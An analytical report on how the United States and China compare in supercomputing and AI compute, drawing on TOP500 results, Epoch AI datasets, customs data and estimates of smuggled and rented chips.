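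| November 2026 | 18 | 163 | at least 11% | |

The June 2025 shares are from a copy of Wikipedia's article *TOP500*. The other shares are national totals divided by the list's total. *An overview of the late 2024 supercomputing landscape in 6 charts* (Buntz, 2024) puts the list's total for November 2024 at 11.72 exaflop/s. The Chinese minimums for 2026 count only LineShine.

In November 2020 China had almost twice as many systems on the list as the United States but less combined speed, because the average American system was more than twice as fast. Since then, a country's number of systems and its share of total speed have sometimes moved in opposite directions. Between June 2025 and June 2026 the number of Chinese systems on the list fell by a third, yet China's share of the total speed rose from about 2% to at least 12%. The share rose because one computing center decided to submit one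 result, not because Chinese computing power had collapsed before June 2025 and then recovered sixfold within a year.

### China's withdrawal

Sources disagree about when China stopped submitting results for its best machines to the TOP500. TechSpot (2026) dates the change to 2023, but insideHPC (2022) reported it in November 2022, and the practice began even earlier. The TOP500's *Highlights* (2021) for November 2021 mentioned reports of several Chinese systems at exaflop speed, none with a submitted LINPACK result. At least two of them appeared in research papers competing for the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award, according to HPCwire. Their owners were evidently willing to describe the machines to other scientists but not to enter them in the ranking.

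The first sign came in June 2021, when China's count fell by 26 systems. The organizers told insideHPC that they had expected more Chinese systems and had no definite explanation. Some of the systems that left the list must have been too fast for newer machines to have pushed them off the bottom. The slowest machine on the list ran at less than 1.7 petaflop/s, so losing 26 systems that way would have lowered China's total by at most about 43 petaflop/s, but the total fell by 119 petaflop/s.

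The 2023 date better fits the later disappearance of ordinary systems. Chinese owners entered two new Lenovo machines in November 2022. The number of Chinese machines on the list then fell by more than a third in a year, and neither the November 2024 nor the June 2025 list had a new one.

US sanctions are the most likely reason, though the evidence is circumstantial. In April 2021, two months before the count dropped, the US Commerce Department put seven Chinese supercomputing organizations on its trade blacklist, including the national center in Shenzhen that now houses LineShine. The export rule of October 2022 also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers of 100 petaflop/s or more at 64 bits. American officials could have used published LINPACK scores above that level to identify which sites to look at. HPCwire also named tensions between the two countries as the likely cause.

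DIGITIMES suggested another explanation in November 2024, that export controls may have limited what China could build. That may well be true, but China kept building supercomputers. It publishes its own list of its 100 fastest machines, and Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List* reported that 21 of the top 50 on one edition had gone into service between 2021 and 2023. That edition had no exaflop machines either, so the fastest systems were missing from the domestic ranking too.

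### The missing company machines

Most American AI companies also stay off the list, which leaves a larger gap than the Chinese absences do. Only one of the ten fastest systems in June 2026, Microsoft's Eagle, belonged to a big American technology company. The other three American machines in the top ten were in government laboratories.

xAI's Colossus is not on the list, but its LINPACK score can be roughly estimated from Eagle's. Eagle has 14,400 H100 chips and scored 561.2 petaflop/s, or about 39 trillion FLOP/s per chip. At that speed per chip, the 200,000 chips Colossus had in March 2025 would score about 7.8 exaflop/s. That would be three and a half times LineShine's score and 40% of the combined score of all 500 machines on the November 2026 list. Colossus would probably be somewhat less efficient because of its size, but it would still be far ahead in first place.

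Companies have little reason to enter the TOP500. Running the benchmark occupies the whole machine for hours, after days of tuning, and that time is more valuable for training models or serving customers. Competitors could also use a published score to work out how many chips a company has. National laboratories have more reason to enter because a high rank is good publicity. Pilz and colleagues built a separate dataset of AI supercomputers to address these gaps in the list.

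The list's slow growth is another sign that the largest hardware purchases are now made outside it. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centers taking up the new hardware. The list's combined speed was 19.57 exaflop/s, about 31% more than a year earlier, while AI training compute grows four- to fivefold a year.

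### Eagle and Fugaku at 64 and 8 bits

Even if every owner took part, LINPACK would be a poor way to rank AI machines, because it measures speed on 64-bit numbers. For example, Eagle was seventh on the June 2026 list with a LINPACK score of 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and Japan's Fugaku was ninth with 4.4 × 10¹⁷. These scores make Eagle look only 27% faster.

At 8 bits, which AI developers increasingly use, each of Eagle's H100s has a rated speed of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so

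Eagle: 14,400 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.85 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Fugaku has no AI chips. Its Fujitsu processors double their speed each time the length of the numbers halves, and going from 64 bits to 8 takes three halvings. The machine's rated speed at 64 bits is 5.37 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so

Fugaku: 5.37 × 10¹⁷ × 2³ ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

At 8 bits Eagle is therefore almost seven times as fast. The difference comes from special circuits in the H100 for multiplying tables of short numbers. They make the H100 thirty times as fast at 8 bits as at 64, whereas Fugaku's processors become only eight times as fast. Fugaku's 8-bit operations also work only on whole numbers, which makes them less useful for training.

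### LineShine

LineShine is in the same position as Fugaku, on a larger scale. The Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center built it at the city's National Supercomputing Center. It has about 45,000 Chinese-designed LX2 processors, each with 304 cores, and its network and operating system are also Chinese. It scored 2.198 exaflop/s on LINPACK, which was 80% of its rated peak of 2.736 and 21% higher than the score of El Capitan, the American nuclear weapons laboratory machine it displaced. It was the first Chinese machine to lead the list since Sunway TaihuLight in 2017.

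Nearly all the other leading machines pair general-purpose processors (CPUs) with accelerators, chips that perform very many simple operations at once. LineShine has only CPUs. TOP500 publishes a second benchmark, HPL-MxP, that shows what this costs at lower precision. The machine again solves a dense system of equations, but it does most of the work on shorter numbers. It then corrects the answer in repeated steps until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. These are the results from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for June, with the speeds in exaflop/s:

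| System | Country | LINPACK | HPL-MxP | HPL-MxP speed relative to LINPACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 times |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 times |
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9 times |
| CHIE-4 | Japan | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 times |

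LineShine drops to fourth place, with less than half of El Capitan's speed. Its gain of 3.6 times is close to the fourfold gain of a processor that doubles its speed at each step from 64 bits to 32 and then to 16. TOP500 attributes the modest gain to the lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators.

The Japanese company SoftBank has an AI machine, CHIE-4, with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. LineShine, the world's top-ranked supercomputer, is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on LINPACK but only 2.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP. At low precision, LineShine therefore does about as much work as 10,000 B200s. That would be useful to an AI company, but Colossus already had 20 times as many chips in early 2025, although they were older and slower. HPL-MxP is only a rough guide to training performance, because solving equations puts different demands on memory and networks than training a model does,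 but the gap between LineShine and Colossus is too large for those differences to matter much.

China did not generally resume reporting its supercomputers after LineShine took first place. According to TOP500 (2026), the ten leading machines in the November list were the same as in June, and China reported no other big system. China's count fell from 30 to 18, which put it seventh among countries. The 27 machines that joined the list replaced 27 others, at least 13 of which were Chinese. China began with only 6% of the entries but accounted for about half of the removals, because its remaining systems are mostly old and few new ones replace them.

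### What LineShine shows about Chinese chip design

LINPACK is a good test of the work LineShine was designed for, and the machine's result is impressive. Dividing its peak by the number of processors gives about 60 trillion FLOP/s per LX2 at 64 bits, compared with about 67 trillion for an H100. For simulating weather or nuclear weapons, China has designed a processor nearly as fast as the H100, which the United States barred it from buying in 2022. The H100's great advantage is in calculations with the shorter numbers that AI uses.

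LineShine's processors also use electricity efficiently. The machine performs 52 billion operations per second per watt, compared with 61 billion for El Capitan, about 15 billion for Fugaku and 6 billion for TaihuLight. It reaches 80% of its rated peak, compared with 64% for El Capitan, which suggests that its Chinese network keeps tens of thousands of processors supplied with data. LineShine also leads on HPCG, a benchmark limited more by memory and communication than by arithmetic, with 22.0 petaflop/s to El Capitan's 17.4. Large AI systems depend on fast memory and networks too, so LineShine's performance in these areas is more relevant to AI than its headline score.

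China has become much less dependent on foreign parts at the top of the list. Tianhe-2A, seventh in November 2021, still used Intel processors. *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, describes LineShine as fully domestic. That is somewhat too strong, because according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade, LineShine's LX2 processor uses the ARMv9 architecture from the British company Arm. Tom's Hardware read the submission as a political statement about the limits of American sanctions. This is plausible, since a center on the US blacklist had little to lose by publishing the result.

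A TOP500 entry lists a processor's name, core count and clock speed, but not which factory made it, how many chips were discarded or what each one cost. A state project can afford 45,000 processors at a price no company would pay. LineShine is therefore better evidence that China can design an advanced processor than that it can make one cheaply in large numbers, as Huawei and other AI chipmakers must.

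A much smaller newcomer to the November list, a China Telecom cloud system, is more relevant to AI. It uses CPUs from the Chinese company Hygon and accelerators from MetaX, also Chinese, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). A Chinese company can evidently now build such a commercial system without Nvidia's chips, although Hygon's processors derive from a design licensed from the American company AMD.

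## How did each country's share of AI supercomputers change from 2019 to 2025?

Pilz and colleagues built their dataset of AI supercomputers to include company machines missing from the TOP500. At the start of 2019, the United States had about 70% of the computing power in the dataset and China had about 20%. China's share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to about 15% in March 2025, when the American share was about 75%. The American lead in 2025 is too large to be an error, even though China's real share that year could have been anywhere from about 8% to 22%. China's 2022 peak may well be an error.

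### Which machines count

A machine counts as an AI supercomputer in the dataset if it uses AI chips, is on a single campus, and is at least 1% as fast as the fastest AI supercomputer running at the time.

The campus condition was a compromise between requiring a single building, which would have split up systems that work as one machine, and setting no distance limit, which would have required network details that owners rarely publish. Google and OpenAI have trained models on several campuses at once, and the dataset counts each campus as a separate machine.

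The 1% condition became stricter as the fastest machines grew. Until August 2024, a new machine could qualify with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents, but by March 2025 it needed 2,000, because xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips. The condition therefore understates the share of a country that spreads its chips over many small sites.

To find the machines, the researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common AI chips), covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. An OpenAI model read the more than 20,000 resulting web pages and picked out about 2,500 possible machines, which the researchers checked by hand. They added machines from the TOP500, papers about AI models and chip rental listings. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for machines in China and Hong Kong.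 The researchers keep the details of that search secret because some Chinese websites cited in earlier reports subsequently lost the information or began to carry malware.

When an owner had not published a machine's speed, they multiplied the number of chips by the rated speed of each. This produced 825 entries, of which they left out 355:

- 113 machines that were still only planned
- 99 that did not meet the definition, mostly because they were too slow
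- 92 possible duplicates
- 36 that were, or might have been, spread over several sites
- 15 that they were not confident existed as described.

The country shares come from the remaining 470.

### From Summit to Colossus

The table lists the fastest AI supercomputer at five dates, by its speed on 16-bit numbers.

| Date | Machine | Owner | AI chips | Speed (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 28,000 | 3.5 |
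| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese state | 108,000 | 6.0 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 38,000 | 14.4 |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 25,000 | 24.3 |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | 198 |

Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubled every nine months. Owners used 1.6 times as many chips each year, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast:

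1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.5

This rate comes from a trend line through 57 machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened. Comparing only Summit with Colossus gives a slower rate of about 2.0-fold a year, because Summit was far ahead of most other machines in 2019. Each year, hardware costs rose 1.9-fold and power needs doubled.

Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, faster than the machines did, because developers also trained for longer. The speed of company machines, each measured at its fastest number precision, grew 3.0-fold a year. The largest training runs lasted 1.4 times as long each year, so together the two account for 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute (3.0 × 1.4). Throughout the period, the largest company machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. A developer with a much smaller machine than the leader's could therefore still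 attempt a training run of the largest size, but with less capacity left for experiments and for serving users.

### Did China really reach 40%?

Sunway OceanLight was the fastest AI supercomputer in June 2021. Like some other very fast Chinese machines, it never appeared on the TOP500 list. It was the first machine in the dataset with more than 100,000 AI chips, if its processors count as AI chips. The researchers were unsure whether to include it because the processors work mainly as CPUs, but they did because the processors can handle 16-bit numbers and the machine was among the ten fastest of its time.

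One doubtful machine could distort the Chinese share, and the published totals allow a rough test. At the end of 2021 the Chinese machines in the dataset had a combined speed of 18.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If that was 40% of the world total, the world total was 47 × 10¹⁸. Leaving out OceanLight gives

(18.8 − 6.0) / (47 − 6.0) ≈ 31%.

OceanLight therefore accounts for nine of the 20 percentage points that China's share had gained since 2019. The dataset also contains 64,000 Shensuan-1 chips, a Chinese design, with a combined speed of roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If these were also in government systems running by then, excluding them along with OceanLight would lower China's share to about 28%. But a fair comparison should exclude American government systems too. Excluding only OceanLight and the American system Summit gives China a share of 34%. A few Chinese government systems therefore explain much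 of the peak, but not all.

The peak depends just as much on when American machines enter the count. Three large ones opened in April and May 2022, according to the table that Epoch AI published with the dataset:

- the Microsoft machine on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 (7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s)
- Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (14.4 × 10¹⁸)
- a group of Google machines in Oklahoma (9.0 × 10¹⁸), which use the company's own AI chips, called TPUs.

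Together they were faster than all the Chinese machines in the dataset at the end of 2021. If nothing else had changed, they would have cut China's share from 40% to 24% in two months.

Some of those dates are uncertain. The researchers usually date a machine from its first public report, which they expect to be a few weeks to a few months late. Google announced its Oklahoma machines in May 2022, when they were already running. If they were running by January, China's share at the peak was 34%. Leaving out OceanLight as well lowers the share to 26%, not far above the 20% of 2019.

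Pilz and colleagues have doubts of their own about the peak. They are unsure whether it reflects a real trend or only their low coverage. They did check their Chinese totals against estimates of all the 16-bit computing power in China by the market research company IDC:

| End of year | Dataset (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | IDC (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
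| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

The researchers found about the usual fraction of China's computing power in 2021, so if the peak in China's share is false, the most likely cause is that they missed more American machines than usual. IDC's figures also suggest that China's capacity doubled during 2021. It then grew only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year through 2024, while the leading machines worldwide grew 2.5-fold a year, so China's share probably did fall after 2022.

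China's share therefore plausibly rose and then fell, but the 40% figure is too uncertain to use as a starting point. Crediting US export controls with cutting the share from 40% to 15% would be especially misleading, because the three American machines that did much to lower it opened about five months before the first controls on AI chips in October 2022.

### The shift from governments to companies

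In 2019 governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in the dataset and companies about 40%. By 2025 companies owned about 80%, governments and universities about 15%, and joint projects the rest. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimate on the dataset's web page, *AI Supercomputers*, that the combined computing power of public machines grew 1.8-fold a year and that of company machines 2.7-fold. The shift may be larger than these figures suggest, because governments announce their machines more readily than companies do.

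The shift happened mainly because companies spend more on supercomputers than governments do. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines, cost about $600 million each, while the hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. In March 2025 El Capitan had 22% of the speed of Colossus. A government usually builds a few machines for research and pays for them from a budget that grows slowly. A company that earns money from AI can build dozens, use them to attract more customers and investors, and then build more.

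The shift favored the United States because most of the companies with the money and customers for AI supercomputers were American. In 2019 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the world market for rented computing, so they knew how to build and run large data centers. By early 2025, American companies had also trained 18 of the 25 models with the most training compute in Epoch AI's records. Germany, Japan and Britain had long been prominent in government supercomputing, but they had no companies buying AI supercomputers on the same scale.

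The shift to company ownership explains why the United States pulled away from Europe and Japan, but it does not fully explain the US lead over China, which has large internet companies of its own. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba also had customers, engineers and data centers. However, American companies were spending much more, and from October 2022 Chinese companies could not legally buy the H100 because of export controls. Of the computing power in the dataset for which the chip type is known, 77% comes from H100s and the closely related H200s.

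The American share of AI supercomputers rose only slightly, from about 70% in 2019, when government machines such as Summit led the field, to about 75% in 2025. Government laboratories had already built the American lead, and companies mostly preserved it.

The line between public and private is less clear in China. Epoch AI classes a project as joint if it has both public and private owners, or if a private project got more than a quarter of its money from a government. Its table lists several of the largest Chinese machines of 2024 as joint.

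### Is the American lead 4.8 or 7.7 times?

In March 2025 the American machines in the dataset had a combined 16-bit speed of 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the Chinese ones 1.9 × 10²⁰, a ratio of 4.8. Measured in H100-equivalents, the totals were 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of 7.7. Both ratios are lower than the "almost 9 times" that Pilz and his coauthors reported. Their statement that the United States had 17 times as much computing capacity as the European Union does match the H100-equivalent totals.

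The two ratios differ because of number precision. For the country totals, the researchers calculated H100-equivalents by dividing each machine's speed at the fastest precision on record (32, 16 or 8 bits) by an H100's speed at 8 bits. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a machine with no faster 8-bit mode counts as half as many H100-equivalents as it would if both were compared at 16 bits. Frontier, for example, is as fast as about 14,600 H100s at 16 bits but counts as only 7,300 H100-equivalents.

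This method hardly affects the American total but nearly halves the Chinese one. Dividing the 16-bit totals by an H100's 16-bit speed, about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, gives

- United States: 9.1 × 10²⁰ / 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 920,000 H100s
- China: 1.9 × 10²⁰ / 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 190,000 H100s.

The published totals are 8% lower for the United States and more than 40% lower for China. The Chinese total could only be that much lower if the machines providing about 85% of the country's 16-bit speed had no faster mode on record.

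Some of those machines use older AI chips or Chinese designs, such as OceanLight's processors, that are no faster at 8 bits than at 16. But the A100, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2022, is twice as fast at 8 bits, so missing hardware is unlikely to explain the whole 85%. Missing data probably explains much of the rest. Chinese owners often announce a single speed without giving the precision, and several large Chinese machines in Epoch AI's table have the same figure for their 16-bit speed and their fastest speed. If those machines have a faster 8-bit mode that nobody reported, 7.7 is too high.

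The ratio of 4.8 could also be too low. Owners who announce only one speed have a reason to choose the highest, so some of the Chinese figures that the researchers recorded as 16-bit speeds may really be 8-bit speeds. That would make China's 16-bit total too high. The true ratio for these machines probably lies between the two ratios. China's share of the total is about 16% when measured by 16-bit speed and about 10% when measured in H100-equivalents.

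The single-campus rule also raises the ratio. Epoch AI's table includes at least three Chinese entries from 2024, totaling about 70,000 H100-equivalents, that the researchers left out of their totals because each was, or might have been, several sites. Chinese computing zones often announce one total for all their campuses. The rule removed at least as much American capacity, including 32,000 chips at the cloud company Lambda and 20,000 at Amazon, but 70,000 H100-equivalents is only 8% of the American total and more than 60% of the Chinese one. Restoring both groups would lower the ratio from 7.7 to about 5. The rule makes sense for ranking individual supercomputers, but it makes the dataset a poorer measure of how many chips each country has.

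### Missing machines on both sides

The researchers estimate that they found only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found about 43% of the H100s that Meta reportedly owned at the end of 2024, but only about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. Google had also probably made more than 4 million TPUs, of which they found fewer than 4%. If all those TPUs were about as fast as the two models in Epoch AI's table, their combined 16-bit speed would be roughly 0.8 to 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about the same as that of all the American machines in the dataset.

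The dataset's gaps are proportionally just as large for China. ByteDance and Tencent reportedly had about 540,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the weaker H20. The dataset contains 8,000 of ByteDance's and none of Tencent's. Most of the 540,000 were probably H20s, since they were mostly bought in 2024, after the H800 ban. Counted as H20s, at a sixth or a seventh of an H100 each, they would add about 80,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents to China's total of 110,000. Including the largest known omissions would therefore nearly double each country's total without greatly changing the ratio between them. This supports the researchers' view that their country shares are broadly right, although the comparison relies on press reports of what companies bought.

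Chinese machines are harder to track because announcements often omit the type and number of chips as well as the precision, and some give only the number of server racks. Owners also have the same reason to stay quiet as with the TOP500, and some of their chips may have been imported illegally. The researchers added fewer Chinese machines for 2021 and 2022 than for earlier years, though the number rose again in 2024. Outsiders can't easily check this work because the public files leave out the names and sources of Chinese machines and round their figures to one significant digit, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, a later version of the dataset's web page.

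The researchers answer these objections mainly by comparing their data with IDC's. Their coverage of China stayed between 10% and 20% from 2020 to 2024, about the same as their estimated coverage of the United States, so they consider the country shares reliable. But that range allows a twofold error, and coverage of China doubled during 2024 alone. That year the Chinese total in the dataset grew 3.5-fold while IDC's estimate grew 1.7-fold, so about half of the apparent growth came from finding more machines.

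The comparison also has no American counterpart, because the researchers found no reliable total for any other country. It can reveal a change in their coverage of China, but not whether they covered the United States equally well. If they found 20% of China's capacity and between 10% and 20% of the world's, then

China's true share = 16% × (world coverage / 20%),

which is between 8% and 16%. The lower half of that range fits better with the estimate of about 10% that Epoch AI reached in 2026 by tracking chips instead of buildings.

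Their other cross-check is weaker. They looked for a machine that could have trained each of the 25 largest Chinese models and found one for about two thirds of them, compared with about half for the 25 largest models worldwide. But eight of the Chinese matches were only plausible guesses, and for four more models the researchers knew of the machine only from reports about the training run itself. The other four models had a confirmed match from an independent source.

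All these calculations assume that the machines nobody found resemble the ones the researchers did find. A single large secret machine could upset that assumption. Suppose that a Chinese company had 100,000 H100s on a campus it had never disclosed. They would add 0.99 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits. The world total in the dataset was about 12.1 × 10²⁰, so China's share would rise from

1.9 / 12.1 ≈ 16% to (1.9 + 0.99) / (12.1 + 0.99) ≈ 22%.

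China may have had enough chips for such a machine. The researchers cite an estimate that smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 AI chips into the country in 2024. Gathering them on one campus unnoticed would have been much harder. One of the largest Chinese machines known to be on a single campus opened in October 2024 with only about a tenth of the speed Colossus had then. Even if China had the secret machine, the United States would have had more than three times as much 16-bit computing power as China.

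The series of country shares ends soon after the paper. Epoch AI gave the same shares for May 2025 as the paper, about three quarters for the United States and 15% for China. By April 2026 it had stopped recommending the dataset behind them and was directing readers to a database of individual data centers.

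## How much AI compute can each country use today?

At the end of 2026 the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China. Estimates range from about 6 to about 13 times as much. Much of the spread comes from differences in which chips count as a country's own.

Suppose a cloud company from Singapore buys 10,000 Nvidia chips, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to ByteDance. A count by location adds the chips to Malaysia's total, a count by ownership adds them to Singapore's, and a count by use adds them to China's. A count by developer covers only the chips that one company's AI team can use for its models. For Seed, ByteDance's AI team, that may be only some of the 10,000, because ByteDance also needs chips to recommend videos.

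The location of computing capacity matters most if governments cut off trade, because a country keeps control of the machines on its own soil. In normal times, the capacity a country's companies use is a better guide to what they can do. Capacity per developer matters most for who can train the best model, because competing companies don't pool their chips.

Pilz and Khan applied several of these counts in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, published in December 2026:

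| What they compare | United States to China |
|---|---|
| Chips located in each country | 11 to 1 |
| Chips that each country's users can draw on | 8.1 to 1 |
| Chips available to the top five developers | 10 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 |

As its title makes plain, the paper argues that US policy should widen the American lead, and it uses the ratios to support that case. For the top five developers, it gives an 80% interval of 6 to 18, meaning a four-in-five chance that the true ratio lies in that range. An error in the estimated number of Chinese chips would move all the ratios in the same direction, so the differences between them are probably more reliable than their exact levels.

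China does better on memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, largely because of the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported H20s with the combined arithmetic speed of about 220,000 H100s before the United States halted sales in April 2025. Each H20 has a sixth or a seventh of an H100's arithmetic speed, so that is 1.3 to 1.5 million chips. An H20 reads its memory slightly faster than an H100 does, so the same chips have the memory bandwidth of more than 1.3 million H100s.

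### Chips in each country

Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips cross a border to reach either country. Using customs records and estimates of China's own production, Epoch AI estimated the American share of global AI compute since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story about the estimate, reports that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026.

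China's share is much larger by number of chips, at about 18%. The two shares together show how much slower its chips are. If China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the compute, and everyone else has 82% and 90%, then the average chip in China has

(10 / 18) / (90 / 82) ≈ 0.51

times the speed of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to China's reliance on weaker models and to export controls.

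Customs records are useful because governments collect them for other purposes, and a company can't keep its imports out of them by saying nothing. But a customs form lists the category and value of the goods, not the chip model, so analysts have to infer how much of the value is AI chips and how fast those chips are. A server may also move to another country after it is first imported.

The customs estimate gives a ratio of about 7 to 1, well below the 11 to 1 that Pilz and Khan give for capacity by location. Growth in the second half of 2026 can't explain the difference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, which adds about 60% in six months. Even if the United States received 78% of the new capacity, the ratio would reach 11 to 1 by December only if China received between 1% and 2%. Huawei's output alone is probably about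 that large, without counting imports, so the two estimates must also differ in method. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American advantage at 9 to 1 in October. Parrack's aim is very different from that of Pilz and Khan, since he argues that the United States has room to slow its AI development, but his ratio falls between the other two.

### Chips that each country's companies own

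Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* separately counts chips by owner. Epoch AI first estimated how many chips Nvidia, AMD and other suppliers had sold, mostly from the suppliers' revenue. It then divided the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and converted them to H100-equivalents by their speed at 8 bits. It repeated the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs and reported the median.

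Companies based in the People's Republic of China own just over 5% of the world total on this count. Their share covers the chips that Epoch AI infers they received: nearly all of the H800s and H20s, a similar AMD chip called the MI308X, and Huawei's Ascend chips. Since the pause in H20 exports, Huawei has supplied more of China's computing power than Nvidia has, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

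Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is about 13 times as much as all Chinese companies owned together. This is the largest of the ratios, and it overstates the difference in what the two countries can use, because the five companies run some of their chips outside the United States and rent many to foreign customers, some of them Chinese. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips.

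Sales figures also include chips that are not yet in use. Suppliers record revenue when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the finished machines can take months to start running. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval in November 2026 are an extreme case, since a supplier could have booked the sale of chips that no Chinese company was yet allowed to use.

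### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about three times the compute of all the H20s China had imported legally before the ban. It gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. If the true figure is at the top of that range, most of China's AI compute at the time was smuggled.

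Someone has to divert a smuggled chip from its legal route and then sell it in China, and Epoch AI made a separate estimate from each end of the trade. For diversion, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of that:

- US prosecutors charged employees of the American server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived.
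- Bloomberg reported on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites.

Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that outsiders detect about a quarter of it, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by a quarter would give 1.1 million. Epoch AI's middle estimate is 530,000 because it first discounted the allegations, for example by assuming that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China.

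The resale-based estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the sellers can advertise. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 of them in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100. The number of chips each one sells is much less certain. The model allows about 200 to 12,000 a year per seller, and more during the months when H20 sales were banned. It then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid the open market, which brings the total to about 700,000 chips.

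The two results are close, but the combined range is probably too narrow. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two models, which narrows the range because high draws from one tend to cancel low draws from the other. That is justified only if the models' errors are unrelated, but both models use some of the same press reports and may count some of the same chips.

Agreement with other groups' estimates is also weaker support than it seems, because the estimates partly share a source. The Center for a New American Security estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended that figure to 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used parts of the center's model for its own resale estimate. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the fast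 Blackwell chips in 2025.

Trade data provide further, independent evidence of chip smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference bought the same mix of chips as the alleged Supermicro shipments, it would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This figure supports the estimate for the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, but adding the two could count some servers twice because the trade data may include servers from those cases.

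The mismatch also shows that Chinese customs offices record some hardware that left other countries under a false description. A customs-based estimate can therefore include smuggled chips that a sales-based estimate counts as belonging to other buyers. That probably explains much of the gap between China's share of the world's chips by ownership (5%) and by location (10%). The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3% of the world total, and adding them raises the 5% to a little over 8%. Using the low end of the smuggling range instead would make China's share about 6.5%, and using the high end would make it about 12.5%.

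### Chips rented abroad

Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, unless the customer was under sanctions or used the chips for a prohibited purpose. Renting can be better than smuggling for a Chinese developer because the cloud company maintains the machines and can offer Nvidia's newest chips in large, well-connected clusters.

No public source records how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the total supply, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. It removes those that went to China or to companies without a cloud business, leaving about 16 million. It then subtracts the compute set aside for the leading American AI developers, leaving about 9 million that customers could rent commercially.

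The Chinese share of this rental market could be large or small. If Chinese customers rented 2% of it, they would have 180,000 H100-equivalents, and 10% would give them 900,000. The larger figure is equal to almost half of China's domestic stock at the end of 2025, which was about 2 million including smuggled chips.

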